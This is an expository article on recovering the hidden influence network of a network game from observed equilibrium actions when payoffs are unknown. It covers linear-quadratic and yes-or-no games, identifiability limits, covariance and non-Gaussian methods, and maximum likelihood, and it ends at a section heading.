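# Inferring the Hidden Network of a Game from Equilibrium Actions When Payoffs Are Unknown

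## What is being inferred, and from what?

A network game is a model of a group in which each member's best choice depends on what certain other members do. Game theorists usually start from a known network and work out how people will behave on it. In the inverse problem, an analyst has a record of what everyone did and wants to know who affects whom, often without knowing what each person stood to gain.

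In a typical case, *Learning Quadratic Games on Networks* (Leng, Dong and colleagues, 2020) analysed survey data on 182 households in a village in rural India, covering 31 choices about rooms, beds and other facilities. A household may gain by doing as its neighbours do, since people tend to follow local norms, so one family's decision to add a room can change what another family wants. The survey did not measure that influence. It did record whom the villagers named as friends, and the paper compared the network it inferred with those friendships. But friendship is only a proxy for influence, since two friends may ignore each other's building plans.

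Xin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Strategic Interactions in Network Games Under Decaying Active Probing*, give a similar example from electricity supply. A company that rewards households for shifting their consumption can see how much each household shifts, but it rarely knows in advance whether one household's shift will lead another to shift too.

### Players, payoffs and equilibrium

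In game theory, the households are called players, and what each one chooses is its action. Players can also be firms, countries or senators. A utility function, or payoff function, gives a player's payoff for every combination of actions. In a network game, that payoff depends on the player's own action and those of its neighbours. The entry G_ij of the interaction matrix G measures how strongly player j's action affects player i, and a zero means no direct effect. Players don't count as their own neighbours, so the diagonal entries are zero. One player can influence another without being influenced in return, although some methods assume for simplicity that influence is mutual.

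A player's best response is the action that pays most, given what the others are doing. In a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium, each player takes a definite action and none can gain by changing theirs alone. Most methods treat the recorded actions as an equilibrium, or as an equilibrium plus some noise. This assumption is strong, but it has practical appeal. Irfan and Ortiz (2013), in *On Influence, Stable Behavior, and the Most Influential Individuals in Networks*, point to the US Senate's 74–26 vote that ended the debt-ceiling crisis of 2011. The votes are on record, but the bargaining behind them would be hard, perhaps impossible, to reconstruct.

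Actions are strategic complements when a neighbour's higher action raises one's own best action, and strategic substitutes when it lowers it. For example, students who share an assignment may work harder when their partners do. For substitutes, Galeotti, Golub and Goyal (2017), in *Targeting Interventions in Networks*, give the example of people who gather information and share it, where each person has less reason to search when their neighbours find out more. Both terms describe only incentives, so actions can be substitutes even when a person benefits from what their neighbours do, as in this example.

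### The linear-quadratic game

For actions that come in degrees, such as hours of effort or money invested, most work uses a payoff that Ballester, Calvó-Armengol and Zenou (2006), in *Who's Who in Networks. Wanted*, made popular. In its usual form player i receives

u_i = b_i a_i − a_i²/2 + β a_i Σ_j G_ij a_j.

Here a_i is the player's action and b_i is the private benefit, the part of the incentive to act that does not depend on anyone else. The second term reduces the payoff at an increasing rate as a_i rises. In the third term, the sum weights each neighbour's action by the strength of the link, and β, the peer-effect strength, scales the total. If the links are positive, a positive β makes actions complements and a negative β makes them substitutes.

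To find the best response, hold the others' actions fixed and ask how u_i changes as a_i rises a little. The rate of change is b_i − a_i + β Σ_j G_ij a_j. The payoff peaks where this rate is zero, which happens at

a_i = b_i + β Σ_j G_ij a_j.

At an equilibrium the equation holds for every player at once. Write a for the list of actions, b for the list of private benefits and I for the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The equations then become (I − βG)a = b, and solving for the actions gives

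a = (I − βG)⁻¹ b.

Suppose three players are in a line, with player 2 in the middle, links of strength 1 between neighbours, and β = 0.5. If everyone has a private benefit of 1, the equilibrium actions are (3, 4, 3). Player 1 should choose 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3, and player 2 should choose 1 + 0.5 × (3 + 3) = 4. If player 1 has a private benefit of 1 and the others have none, the actions become (1.5, 1, 0.5). Player 3 has no link to player 1 and no private benefit, but still acts because player 2 does.

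The formula can also be written as the series b + βGb + β²G²b + ⋯, whose terms Golub (2026), in *Spectral Methods in Microeconomics*, interprets as effects spreading through the network. In the line, player 1's benefit first raises player 2's action by 0.5. That raises the actions of players 1 and 3 by 0.25 each, which raises player 2's by another 0.25, and so on in ever smaller steps. Player 3's increases, 0.25 + 0.125 + ⋯, add up to the 0.5 above.

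The ripples must die out, which they do if the spectral radius of βG, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, is below 1. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches a vector that it does not turn. Each ripple is the previous one multiplied by βG, so the ripples can grow without limit if the spectral radius is above 1. In economic terms, the players' influence on one another must not outweigh the rising cost of their own effort. For the line, the spectral radius is about 0.71 with β = 0.5 and about 1.41 with β = 1. With β = 1, if everyone started from zero and kept responding to the others' last actions, the actions would run (1, 1, 1), (2, 3, 2), (4, 5, 4), (6, 9, 6) and keep growing.

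The equation still has a solution at β = 1, which is (−2, −3, −2), but negative values are meaningless if actions are hours of effort. Bramoullé and Kranton (2015) point out in *Games Played on Networks* that when actions can be any number, a unique equilibrium exists for almost every peer-effect strength, and that the condition on the eigenvalues makes it stable, so that players return to it after a small disturbance.

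### Yes-or-no choices

Irfan and Ortiz proposed the linear influence game for binary choices, such as a yes-or-no vote or a decision whether to vaccinate. Every action is +1 or −1. Player i adds up the other players' actions, weighting each by G_ij, and compares the total with a personal threshold t_i. The best response is +1 if the total is above the threshold, −1 if it is below, and either if the two are equal. Player i's payoff is a_i(Σ_j G_ij a_j − t_i), and a set of actions is an equilibrium exactly when every player's payoff is at least zero. Entries of G may be negative, as they might be between senators of opposing parties.

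Bramoullé and Kranton show that the same linear rule underlies both kinds of game. When only two values are permitted, a player works out which number would be ideal if any were available, then picks the permitted value closer to it. A player with a high private benefit therefore has a low threshold.

The number of equilibria does change when choices are binary. For the same three players in a line, with unit links and thresholds of zero, two of the eight possible combinations of choices are equilibria: all +1 and all −1. Other games have none. In *On Signed Network Games with Binary Actions*, Vanelli, Arditti and colleagues (2025) cite matching pennies, in which one player wants to match the other and the other wants to differ, so one of them always has a reason to switch. A method for yes-or-no data therefore has to handle games with several possible outcomes, whereas the stable linear-quadratic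 game has only one.

### From a table of actions to a network

The data form a table with a row for each of the N players and a column for each of the K rounds. A round is one play of the game on a fixed network. In the village, N is 182 and K is 31, with each facility counting as a round. The goal is to use this table to estimate G, which has N rows and N columns.

The village table has 5,642 entries, but even if all links are mutual, inferring the network means deciding whether each of 16,471 pairs of households is linked. The private benefits are usually unknown too, and they can differ from round to round (a family may care more about beds than about rooms), which adds another 5,642 unknowns. With so many more unknowns than observations, the actions may not determine the network at all. The rounds also need to differ, because if private benefits never changed, a linear-quadratic game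 would produce the same actions every time, and thirty-one columns would give no more information than one.

### How much of the payoff is known

Payoffs can be unknown to different degrees. The form of a utility function is the equation, and its parameters are the numbers in it, such as β, the private benefits or the thresholds.

If the analyst knows the form and the parameters and lacks only G, algebra can recover G from enough varied rounds. In the line of three players, giving each player in turn a private benefit of 1 produces the actions (1.5, 1, 0.5), (1, 2, 1) and (0.5, 1, 1.5). Inverting the 3-by-3 matrix with these rows yields I − 0.5G exactly. This is rarely possible with real data. Honorio and Ortiz (2012), in *Learning the Structure and Parameters of Large-Population Graphical Games from Behavioral Data*, expect the parameters to be unavailable in most real settings. The methods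 that come nearest to this case assume a form and measure something that shifts the private benefits.

More often the analyst assumes the form of the payoffs and leaves the parameters unknown. Maximum likelihood methods for yes-or-no choices, such as Honorio and Ortiz's, assume a linear influence game and estimate its influences and thresholds. Sparse regression methods typically assume an equation for the best response and estimate each player's neighbours separately. The convex optimisation method of Leng and colleagues assumes the linear-quadratic payoff and estimates the private benefits together with G, but the analyst must supply or tune β. Xin and colleagues observe players adjusting over time and assume the same payoff, with unknown but constant private benefits.

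Finally, even the form of the utility function may be unknown. In *Learning to Infer Structures of Network Games*, Rossi, Monti and colleagues (2022) train a neural network to predict links directly from actions, without specifying a utility function. They object that most earlier methods require explicit knowledge of that function. The objection is fair about the function's form, but less so about its parameters, which several of those methods estimate. Their own method needs training examples from games that share the same unknown utility function and whose networks are already known.

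The equilibrium formula holds under somewhat weaker conditions than linear-quadratic utility. *A Theory of Network Games Part I* (Root and Sadler, 2026) derives the conditions that linear-quadratic utility places on a player's preferences. One is that an extra unit of action from one neighbour always has the same effect as some fixed amount from another. A second is that best responses are linear, and a third concerns how the player ranks actions that are not best responses. Equilibrium data involve only best responses, so the formula also holds for some utility functions that violate the third condition.

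For the same reason, no method can recover a utility function in full from equilibrium actions. If β is −0.5 in the line of three and private benefits are 1, the actions are (1, 0, 1), so the middle player, who has two active neighbours, does nothing. Galeotti and colleagues describe two games that could produce these actions. In one, players compete by investing and lose when their neighbours invest more. In the other, the information game, players gain when their neighbours do more. Both games have the same best responses, so an analyst who sees only (1, 0, 1) cannot tell which was played. Root and Sadler call utility functions with the same best responses strategically equivalent.

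### Covariance, sparsity penalties and AUC

The simplest clue to a link is that two players' actions rise and fall together, which covariance measures. Covariance is the average, over all rounds, of the product of the two players' deviations from their own average actions. Dividing it by both players' standard deviations gives the correlation, which lies between −1 and 1. Leng and colleagues note that if links are mutual and private benefits are independent with equal variance, the covariances of equilibrium actions are proportional to the entries of (I − βG)⁻². For the line of three at β = 0.5, this gives a correlation of about 0.87 between neighbours and about 0.71 between players 1 and 3, who have no link. A high correlation is therefore weak evidence of a link. When β is close to zero, the actions are nearly independent and contain almost no information about G.

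Since unknowns outnumber observations, many methods assume that the network is sparse, with few links per player. They pick the G that minimises the mismatch with the data plus a sparsity penalty, which is λ times the sum of the absolute values of G's entries, where the analyst chooses λ. This is called an ℓ1 or lasso penalty, and it sets weak entries to exactly zero. Suppose fitting the data alone gives an influence of 0.3. Minimising ½(x − 0.3)² + 0.5|x| gives x = 0. With a squared penalty instead, minimising ½(x − 0.3)² + 0.25x² gives x = 0.2, which is smaller but still a link. However, the ℓ1 penalty also shrinks the true links and can erase weak but real influences.

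Methods usually return a score for each pair of players, and researchers test the scores against a network they already know. The most common measure is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen true link scores higher than a randomly chosen non-link. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Plain accuracy would be misleading when few pairs have links. In one kind of network that Leng and colleagues simulated, each pair has a link with probability 0.2, so a program that always answers "no link" is right about 80% of the time without finding any links, but its AUC is only 0.5. The AUC measures only the ranking. In the line of three, the correlations rank both links above the non-link and so have an AUC of 1, but they don't show what cutoff would separate links from non-links.

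### What a recovered network is for

With an estimate of G, an analyst can ask whose behaviour matters most. Ballester and colleagues define the key player as the one whose removal changes total activity the most. In the line of three with β = 0.5 and private benefits of 1, total activity is 10. Removing player 1 lowers it to 4, because the remaining pair choose 2 each. Removing player 2 lowers it to 2, because the other two are then isolated and choose 1 each. Player 2 is therefore the key player. Player 2 is also the most active here, but Ballester and colleagues show that this need not be true of the key player. Golub instead considers a small rise in one player's private benefit. Each unit of the rise adds 4 to total activity if player 2 receives it, or 3 if player 1 or player 3 does. Researchers have used such models to study criminal networks, effort in classrooms and public support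 for industrial research.

Galeotti and colleagues ask how a planner with a limited budget should change private benefits to raise everyone's total payoff. The answer depends on both G and the sign of β. With substitutes, the planner should avoid encouraging two neighbours at once, because each one's extra effort discourages the other's. This problem requires more information than finding the key player, because the planner also has to know whether players gain or lose from what their neighbours do. The investment and information games show that the planner cannot learn this from equilibrium actions alone.

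For yes-or-no choices, Irfan and Ortiz look for a small set of players whose choices rule out every equilibrium except a desired one. In the line of three with zero thresholds, any single player is enough, because the only equilibria are all +1 and all −1. If one player chooses +1, the only equilibrium consistent with that choice is all +1.

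## Do the actions determine the network?

More data of the same kind cannot always reveal a network, because two different networks may produce the same actions, or the same distribution of actions over many rounds. A network is identifiable if, under the stated assumptions, unlimited data of the given kind would determine it. For continuous actions, most of those assumptions concern the private benefits. In yes-or-no games, different influences and thresholds can likewise lead to the same set of equilibria.

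### Unrestricted private benefits

If private benefits can take any values, every network fits every dataset. The equilibrium condition is (I − βG)a = b, so for any G and β, an analyst can compute private benefits that make the observed actions an equilibrium. For example, the actions (3, 4, 3) came from three players in a line who all had a private benefit of 1. They are also the equilibrium of an empty network with private benefits (3, 4, 3), and of a triangle, where all three players are linked to each other, with β = 0.5 and private benefits (−0.5, 1, −0.5). Observing more rounds doesn't help, because each round adds N new actions and N new unknown private benefits.

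The empty network, in which people differ in what they want and ignore one another, is a serious rival explanation that the actions alone cannot rule out. To infer links, an analyst has to restrict the private benefits somehow.

Research on inverse game theory usually avoids this problem by taking the structure as given and inferring only the payoffs. Kuleshov and Schrijvers (2016), in *Inverse Game Theory*, look for payoffs that would make the observed play a correlated equilibrium, a broader concept than Nash equilibrium in which an outside mediator may coordinate the players. For each pair of actions, the condition that a player gains nothing by switching from one to the other is a linear inequality in that player's payoffs. Linear programming can therefore find suitable payoffs in time polynomial in the size of the game for many common kinds of game.

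The payoffs it finds are still not unique. If every payoff is zero, nobody gains by switching, so any behaviour is an equilibrium. Kuleshov and Schrijvers exclude this case by requiring each player's payoff parameters to add up to 1. In games on a network, however, a payoff that is the same for every outcome can meet this requirement and also makes any behaviour an equilibrium, so they suggest adding a criterion for choosing among the solutions.

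They also prove that finding the payoffs and the structure together is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. In each game constructed for the proof, the analyst must choose one of three candidate networks, each with a single link. The players' utilities are the same in all the games, so a choice in one game can rule out a choice in another, and finding a consistent set of choices is as hard as a well-known logic puzzle. This is a worst-case result for networks that can change from game to game, so it doesn't show that one fixed network is hard to infer from many rounds.

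Recent work often makes the same split between what is assumed and what is estimated. *Suboptimality Loss for Inverse Learning from Imperfect Equilibria* (2026) assumes a known form of utility and estimates its parameters from actions that are only roughly in equilibrium. The utility can be quadratic, so the influences could be among the parameters. But the parameters must stay the same in every observation, and anything that changes between observations must come from a signal that the analyst sees. The method therefore doesn't allow for private benefits that vary freely and are unobserved.

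### One covariance, several explanations

One natural restriction treats private benefits as random, with the same distribution in every round. Many rounds then reveal the joint distribution of the actions. Leng and colleagues and Rossi and colleagues both use Gaussian (bell-curve) private benefits, which make the actions Gaussian too. Means and covariances describe a Gaussian distribution completely, so the data can reveal nothing more.

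Suppose two players' actions each have a variance of 2.22, and their covariance is 1.78. At least three explanations fit these numbers equally well. In the table, an influence is βG_ij, the amount one player's best action rises when the other's action rises by one unit.

| Explanation | Influence of 1 on 2 | Influence of 2 on 1 | Variances of private benefits | Correlation of private benefits | Rise in player 2's action if b_1 rises by 1 |
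|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual influence | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 and 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| One-way influence | 0.8 | 0 | 2.22 and 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |
| No influence | 0 | 0 | 2.22 and 2.22 | 0.80 | 0 |

In the one-way case, player 1's action equals player 1's private benefit, with variance 2.22. Player 2's action is 0.8 times player 1's action plus an independent private benefit, so its variance is 0.64 × 2.22 + 0.80 = 2.22 and the covariance between the two actions is 0.8 × 2.22 = 1.78. Reversing the players' roles gives a fourth explanation.

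Infinitely many other networks fit the same data, even if the private benefits are independent. For almost any influence x of player 2 on player 1, the data also fit an influence of (0.8 − x)/(1 − 0.8x) of player 1 on player 2. With x = 0.9 this is about −0.36, so player 2 wants to move against player 1 even though their actions have a correlation of 0.8. The covariance therefore doesn't even determine whether an influence is positive or negative.

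As the last column of the table shows, a planner who raises player 1's private benefit by 1 would raise player 2's action by 0.67, by 0.80 or not at all, depending on which explanation is true. Dadgostari and Nazemi (2026) prove a general result of this kind in *Equilibrium Causal Games*. For certain groups of players with Gaussian inputs, many models have the same covariance but nearly always imply different effects on one player of an intervention on another.

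The algebra for N players is short. Write Σ_b for the covariance matrix of the private benefits. The inverse of the covariance matrix of the actions is then

(I − βG)ᵀ Σ_b⁻¹ (I − βG),

where the superscript T means that rows and columns trade places. Gaussian data determine this product and, apart from the average actions, nothing else. If Σ_b can be any covariance matrix, then for practically any G there is a Σ_b that gives the right product, so the data say nothing about the network.

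Assuming that private benefits are independent and all have a variance of 1 helps less than one might hope. The product becomes (I − βG)ᵀ(I − βG), which doesn't change if I − βG is multiplied on the left by a rotation. *A Covariance Matching Approach to Graph Topology Identification* (Han, Rajan and Leus, 2026) compares the N(N − 1)/2 free numbers in an N-dimensional rotation with the N equations that come from the rule that no player influences themselves. For two players, the equations are enough to rule out every explanation in the table except the mutual one. For four players they leave two free numbers, and for the 182 households in the Indian village they leave 16,289.

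Sparsity narrows the choice, since most rotations turn zeros into non-zero influences. *Characterizing Distribution Equivalence and Structure Learning for Cyclic and Acyclic Directed Graphs* (2019) uses this idea to test whether two directed networks are equivalent, which they are if rotations can turn each network's pattern of zeros into the other's. Some sparse networks are still equivalent under this test, such as the two one-way networks in the table, which each have a single link but in opposite directions.

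### An unknown response function

In the linear-quadratic game, the matrix (I − βG)⁻¹ turns private benefits into actions. An analyst who doesn't know the form of the payoffs can't rely on this formula, and might assume only that the matrix is some sum of powers of G, as it is in the linear-quadratic game, but with unknown weights.

If G is symmetric, meaning that any two players influence each other equally, such a sum has the same eigenvectors as G. An eigenvector is a pattern of values across the players that the matrix only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. The unknown weights change only the eigenvalues. *Network Topology Inference from Spectral Templates* (Segarra, Marques and colleagues, 2016) shows that when the inputs are independent with equal variance, the covariance matrix of the outputs also keeps the network's eigenvectors but obscures its eigenvalues. Unless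 the analyst adds other requirements, any symmetric matrix with those eigenvectors could then be the network, including the covariance matrix itself.

Three unknown numbers can be enough to hide a network in this way. Rossi and colleagues consider linear-quadratic games with homophily, the tendency of linked players to have similar private benefits. They measure it by a number α, which runs from 0 for unrelated private benefits to 1 for the strongest homophily. With an extra factor s for the scale of the private benefits, their covariance matrix for the actions is

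s (I − βG)⁻¹ (I − αG)⁻¹ (I − βG)⁻¹.

The following example is a new calculation from this formula and is not in their paper. Five players sit in a circle, and each has two links of weight 0.5. These links go to the two adjacent players in one network, the ring, and to the two opposite players in the other, the five-pointed star. The two networks share no links, and together they use all ten pairs of players.

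Both networks have the same eigenvectors: a constant pattern, two waves that go round the circle once, and two waves that go round it twice. The networks differ only in which eigenvalue each wave has.

| Pattern | Eigenvalue in the ring | Eigenvalue in the star | Eigenvalue of the covariance matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 1 | 4.00 |
| Once round (two waves) | 0.309 | −0.809 | 1.40 |
| Twice round (two waves) | −0.809 | 0.309 | 0.51 |

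The last column comes from the ring with β = 0.5, α = 0 and s = 1. Each eigenvalue λ of the network then gives an eigenvalue 1/(1 − 0.5λ)² of the covariance matrix. For the star to match, s/((1 − βλ)²(1 − αλ)) must take the same three values when λ is 1, −0.809 and 0.309 in turn. These three equations in three unknowns have a solution at β ≈ −0.669, α ≈ 0.953 and s ≈ 0.521.

The two covariance matrices are therefore the same, with a correlation of about 0.52 between players next to each other and about 0.26 between players opposite each other. In the first explanation, the actions are complements, the private benefits are unrelated and the network is a ring. In the second, the actions are substitutes, linked players have very similar private benefits and the network has none of the ring's links. If the data are Gaussian, we cannot tell which explanation is correct, however many rounds we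 observe.

The coincidence depends on symmetry. The ring has only three distinct eigenvalues, and there are three unknown numbers to adjust. Most irregular networks have N distinct eigenvalues, and adjusting three numbers can rarely match them all. Outside information also helps. If the analyst knew that α was zero, no choice of β and s would make the star fit. The training examples that Rossi and colleagues use can supply such information.

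### Players missing from the data

So far the analyst has seen every player's action. Suppose instead that players 1 and 2 have no link to each other, but each has a mutual influence of 0.4 with a third player who is missing from the data. In equilibrium a_1 = b_1 + 0.4a_3 and a_3 = b_3 + 0.4a_1 + 0.4a_2. Putting the second equation into the first and collecting terms gives

0.84a_1 = 0.16a_2 + b_1 + 0.4b_3.

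Dividing by 0.84 shows that player 1 appears to respond to player 2 with a strength of 0.16/0.84, or about 0.19. By the same steps, player 2 appears to respond to player 1 just as strongly.

The missing player also makes the apparent private benefits correlated, because 0.4b_3 enters both players' equations. If b_1, b_2 and b_3 are independent with equal variance, the two visible actions have a correlation of about 0.48. An analyst who overlooks player 3 and assumes mutual influence and independent private benefits will estimate an influence of about 0.26. The problem grows quickly with the number of neighbours. A missing player with mutual links to ten others creates an apparent link between each of their 45 pairs, which may make a sparse network look dense.

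No amount of data on the two visible players can reveal the error, because another possible game produces identical actions in every round. The rearranged equations describe that game, in which players 1 and 2 influence each other with a strength of 0.19 and a common shock moves their private benefits.

*Distributional Equivalence in Linear Non-Gaussian Latent-Variable Cyclic Causal Models* (Dai, Albrecht and colleagues, 2026) shows which networks with hidden members are indistinguishable when the model is linear and the independent inputs are not Gaussian. A group of hidden players that directly influences only one player outside the group cannot be detected, because a simpler model without the group fits equally well. Once such players are removed, the data determine how many hidden players remain. In the example, player 3 influences two visible players and would appear as a third independent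 source of variation in two actions. A class of networks would still fit the data, including the one with the direct link.

In a more extreme case, the analyst sees only unknown mixtures of the actions, such as readings from sensors that each pick up several players. Dadgostari and Nazemi show that passive data from a stable linear system then leave the influences completely undetermined if there are two or more players and nothing is known in advance about who influences whom.

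### Mutual influence and equal variances

The covariance matrix of the actions is enough to identify the network if G is symmetric, the equilibrium is stable, and private benefits are independent with a common variance σ². The inverse of the covariance matrix is then (I − βG)²/σ², so the influences can be recovered by taking a matrix square root.

Just as 9 has two square roots, 3 and −3, a matrix with N eigenvalues has square roots that differ in the sign chosen for each eigenvalue. Han and colleagues treat these signs as the unknowns and use the zero diagonal of the network to choose among the 2^N combinations. But stability requires every eigenvalue of I − βG to be positive, which leaves only one square root. The diagonal entries of I − βG must all be 1, which also determines σ.

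For the two players with variance 2.22 and covariance 1.78, the inverse covariance matrix has 1.25 on its diagonal and −1 elsewhere. Its positive square root has 1 on the diagonal and −0.5 elsewhere, so each player influences the other with a strength of 0.5. If stability were not required, a second solution would also fit, in which each influences the other with a strength of 2 and private benefits have a variance of 4.

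The square root yields only the product βG. Doubling every link and halving β leaves this product unchanged, so separating β from G requires a convention. Leng and colleagues fix the sum of the entries of G at N. For the line of three players, whose entries add up to 4, this reduces each link from 1 to 0.75 and raises β from 0.5 to about 0.67. The convention doesn't change which links exist or their relative strengths. The sign of β is meaningful only if we know something about the signs of the links, for example that none are negative.

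These assumptions determine the answer as much as the data do. All three explanations in the earlier table have the same covariance matrix, so the square root gives a mutual influence of 0.5 for each of them, including the one with no influence. Assuming symmetry is also a substantive restriction because, as Dadgostari and Nazemi explain, it corresponds to assuming a potential game, in which a single function tracks every player's gain from changing their action. They propose testing this where the influences can be found by other means. In a slightly broader class of potential games, which allows each player's gains a different weight, the product of the influences around any loop of players must be the same in both directions.

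Too few rounds can also be an obstacle in practice. A covariance matrix estimated from 31 rounds has at most 31 non-zero eigenvalues, so for 182 households it has no inverse. Using the square root requires at least as many varied rounds as players, and many more for an accurate estimate.

If influence can run one way, a single covariance matrix is not enough to determine the network, but several can be. *Directed Graph Topology Inference via Graph Filter Identification* (Shafipour, Buciulea and colleagues, 2026) considers data that fall into groups with different, known input covariance matrices. In a game, the groups could be sets of rounds about different topics, with the covariance of private benefits modelled from the players' characteristics. One group determines the response matrix only up to a rotation. Two sufficiently different groups reduce the possibilities to at most 2^N, and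 four groups can determine the matrix up to its overall sign. In a linear-quadratic game, inverting the response matrix then gives I − βG, and the sign is fixed because the diagonal entries must be 1. The method requires knowing how private benefits vary together in each group, which is a strong assumption because those benefits are unobserved.

### Private benefits that are not Gaussian

The rotation problem arises because independent Gaussian inputs with equal variance form a round cloud, which looks the same after any rotation. Other distributions form clouds with corners or uneven edges, so you can see when they have been rotated.

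Suppose each private benefit in the two-player example takes one of two equally likely values, one positive and one negative. Under mutual influence, the actions are (2, 2), (0.67, −0.67) or the negatives of these pairs. Under one-way influence from player 1, they are (1.49, 2.09), (1.49, 0.30) or the negatives of these pairs. In both cases each variance is still 2.22 and the covariance is still 1.78, but a plot of the actions would show whether the influence was mutual or one-way.

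In *Discovering Cyclic Causal Models by Independent Components Analysis*, Lacerda, Spirtes and colleagues (2012) turn this idea into a method for linear systems with feedback, which have the same equilibrium equations as the linear-quadratic game. Independent components analysis searches for combinations of the actions that are as independent of one another as possible. In the game, the combination a_i − β Σ_j G_ij a_j equals player i's private benefit. If private benefits are independent and at most one is Gaussian, the search therefore recovers the rows of I − βG.

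The rows are recovered in an unknown order and at an unknown scale. Setting the diagonal entries to 1 fixes the scale. The order is harder to determine because nothing marks which private benefit belongs to which player. If influence never runs in a circle, only one order avoids a zero on the diagonal, and the network is fully identified. Feedback allows more than one order. For the two players with mutual influence, the rows are (1, −0.5) and (−0.5, 1). Swapping and rescaling them gives (1, −2) and (−2, 1), so the influences become 2 instead of 0.5. Again, stability rules out the second answer.

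Lacerda and colleagues prove that stability identifies the correct network whenever no player belongs to more than one loop of influence. Each alternative then reverses at least one loop, and the product of the influences around a reversed loop is the inverse of the original product. If the original product is smaller than 1 in size, the reversed one is larger than 1, so the alternative is unstable. When loops overlap, several stable candidates can remain, but do not always. The line of three players has two overlapping loops, one for each mutual link. Three orders of its rows avoid zeros on the diagonal, and still only the correct one is stable.

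*Causal Discovery for Linear Non-Gaussian Models with Disjoint Cycles* (2025) proves that two directed networks are indistinguishable exactly when permuting the equations along separate loops turns one into the other. *Near-Optimal Experiment Design in Linear non-Gaussian Cyclic Models* (2025) describes the same step as reversing a loop. These reversals never change which players can influence each other, directly or through others, or which groups of such players lie upstream of other groups. An analyst may therefore still learn these two features without being able to identify every link.

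The method needs many rounds, because features beyond the covariance are hard to estimate. Lacerda and colleagues demonstrated it on 15,000 samples from a five-variable system and got two candidates, of which the stable one was correct. The village survey has only 31 rounds.

Independence is the more serious requirement. A bad harvest or a new subsidy could change the private benefits of a whole village at once. Such a shock acts like a hidden common cause, and *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) notes that the basic argument no longer identifies the influences directly in that case. Some directions of influence may still be recoverable.

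### Eigenvectors and sparsity

When the response function is unknown and the network is symmetric, the covariance of the actions can reveal at most the network's eigenvectors. Segarra and colleagues look for a network that has those eigenvectors and meets three requirements: no player influences themselves, no link is negative, and the first player's links add up to 1, which only sets the scale. Knowing the eigenvectors reduces the unknowns from N(N − 1)/2 link strengths to N eigenvalues.

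Sometimes these requirements leave a single network. The zero diagonal gives one linear equation in the eigenvalues for each player, whose coefficients are the squares of that player's entries in the eigenvectors. If N − 1 of the equations are independent, they determine the eigenvalues up to scale. For the line of three, the coefficients are (0.25, 0.5, 0.25) for players 1 and 3 and (0.5, 0, 0.5) for player 2. Two of the three equations are independent, and together they make the middle eigenvalue zero and the outer two equal and opposite, which is enough to recover the line. The analyst doesn't need to know β or the form of the response.

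If several networks remain, Segarra and colleagues choose the one with the fewest links. Minimising the number of links directly is NP-hard, so they minimise the sum of the absolute link strengths instead. They prove that this gives the sparsest network under two conditions on the eigenvectors and the positions of the true links. An analyst can't check these conditions on real data without already knowing the network.

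The approach still works under some kinds of homophily. The kind in Rossi and colleagues' formula, for example, leaves the eigenvectors unchanged, although it would cause errors in the square-root method. If private benefits are correlated for reasons unrelated to the network, however, the eigenvectors do change. With few rounds, the analyst can estimate only some of the eigenvectors, and Segarra and colleagues adapt their method to this case.

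Sparsity cannot distinguish the ring from the star, because both have five links and the absolute strengths of their links have the same sum. Any weighted average of the two networks also has the same eigenvectors and the same sum, so the ring, the star and any mixture of them are equally good solutions to the minimisation. Deciding between them takes other information, such as measured differences in the players' incentives or a record of what happens when someone intervenes on a single player.

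## How does maximum likelihood recover influences from yes-or-no choices?

Honorio and Ortiz use maximum likelihood, which means choosing the model that makes the observed data most probable. From this they derive a criterion for choosing a game: its equilibria should include most of the observed profiles (a profile is one choice per player) and few others. Without the limit on other equilibria, it would be too easy to fit the data perfectly. For example, in a linear influence game with no influences and thresholds of zero, every player is always indifferent, so every profile is an equilibrium and the game fits any record of votes.

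### The likelihood

The analyst doesn't know which rounds ended in an equilibrium. In each round of Honorio and Ortiz's model, the players reach an equilibrium with probability q, and every equilibrium is equally likely. Otherwise they reach a non-equilibrium profile, again with each equally likely. The influences and thresholds stay the same in every round.

Suppose a game has M equilibria among the 2^N possible profiles. Each equilibrium has probability q/M, and each other profile has probability (1 − q)/(2^N − M). Let c be the game's coverage, the fraction of observed rounds that are equilibria of the game, and let p = M/2^N be the share of all possible profiles that are equilibria. The average log-likelihood per round is

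c ln(q/M) + (1 − c) ln((1 − q)/(2^N − M)).

Substituting M = p2^N turns this into

c ln(q/p) + (1 − c) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) − N ln 2.

For a given game, the best q is c, or just below 1 if the game covers every round. The last term is the same for all games, so comparing games means comparing the score

c ln(c/p) + (1 − c) ln((1 − c)/(1 − p)).

This is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is zero when c equals p and grows as c rises above p. A high score therefore requires a set of equilibria that covers much of the data but makes up a small share of the possible profiles.

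For example, suppose two players make the same choice in nine rounds out of ten. In a coordination game, where each player wants to match the other, the equilibria are the two matching profiles. Coverage is 0.9 and the share is 0.5, so the score is 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2, or about 0.37 nats per round (a nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms). A game in which every profile is an equilibrium scores 0, as does a game with no equilibria, such as matching pennies. Over ten rounds the difference is 3.7 nats, so the data are about 40 times as probable under the coordination game as under either of the others.

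The same coverage gives a higher score in a larger group. If a ten-player game has two equilibria that cover 90% of the rounds, the score is about 5.3, because only 2 of the 1,024 possible profiles are equilibria.

Two games with different equilibria can have the same score. If both players instead want to differ, the equilibria are the two profiles with different choices, coverage is 0.1, and the score is again 0.37. With q = 0.1, this game gives every profile the same probability as the coordination game does with q = 0.9. Honorio and Ortiz exclude such cases by requiring q to be greater than p, which makes every equilibrium more likely than every non-equilibrium. They prove that the distribution of profiles then determines both q and the set of equilibria.

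*From Behavior to Sparse Graphical Games* (Ghoshal and Honorio, 2016) rewrites the model in a way that makes this requirement easier to understand. In the coordination game with q = 0.9, it is as if the players chose an equilibrium in 80% of rounds and a completely random profile in the other 20%. Half of the random profiles are also equilibria, which brings the total to 90%. Requiring q to exceed p means that the first percentage, here 80%, must be positive.

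### Replacing the likelihood with convex losses

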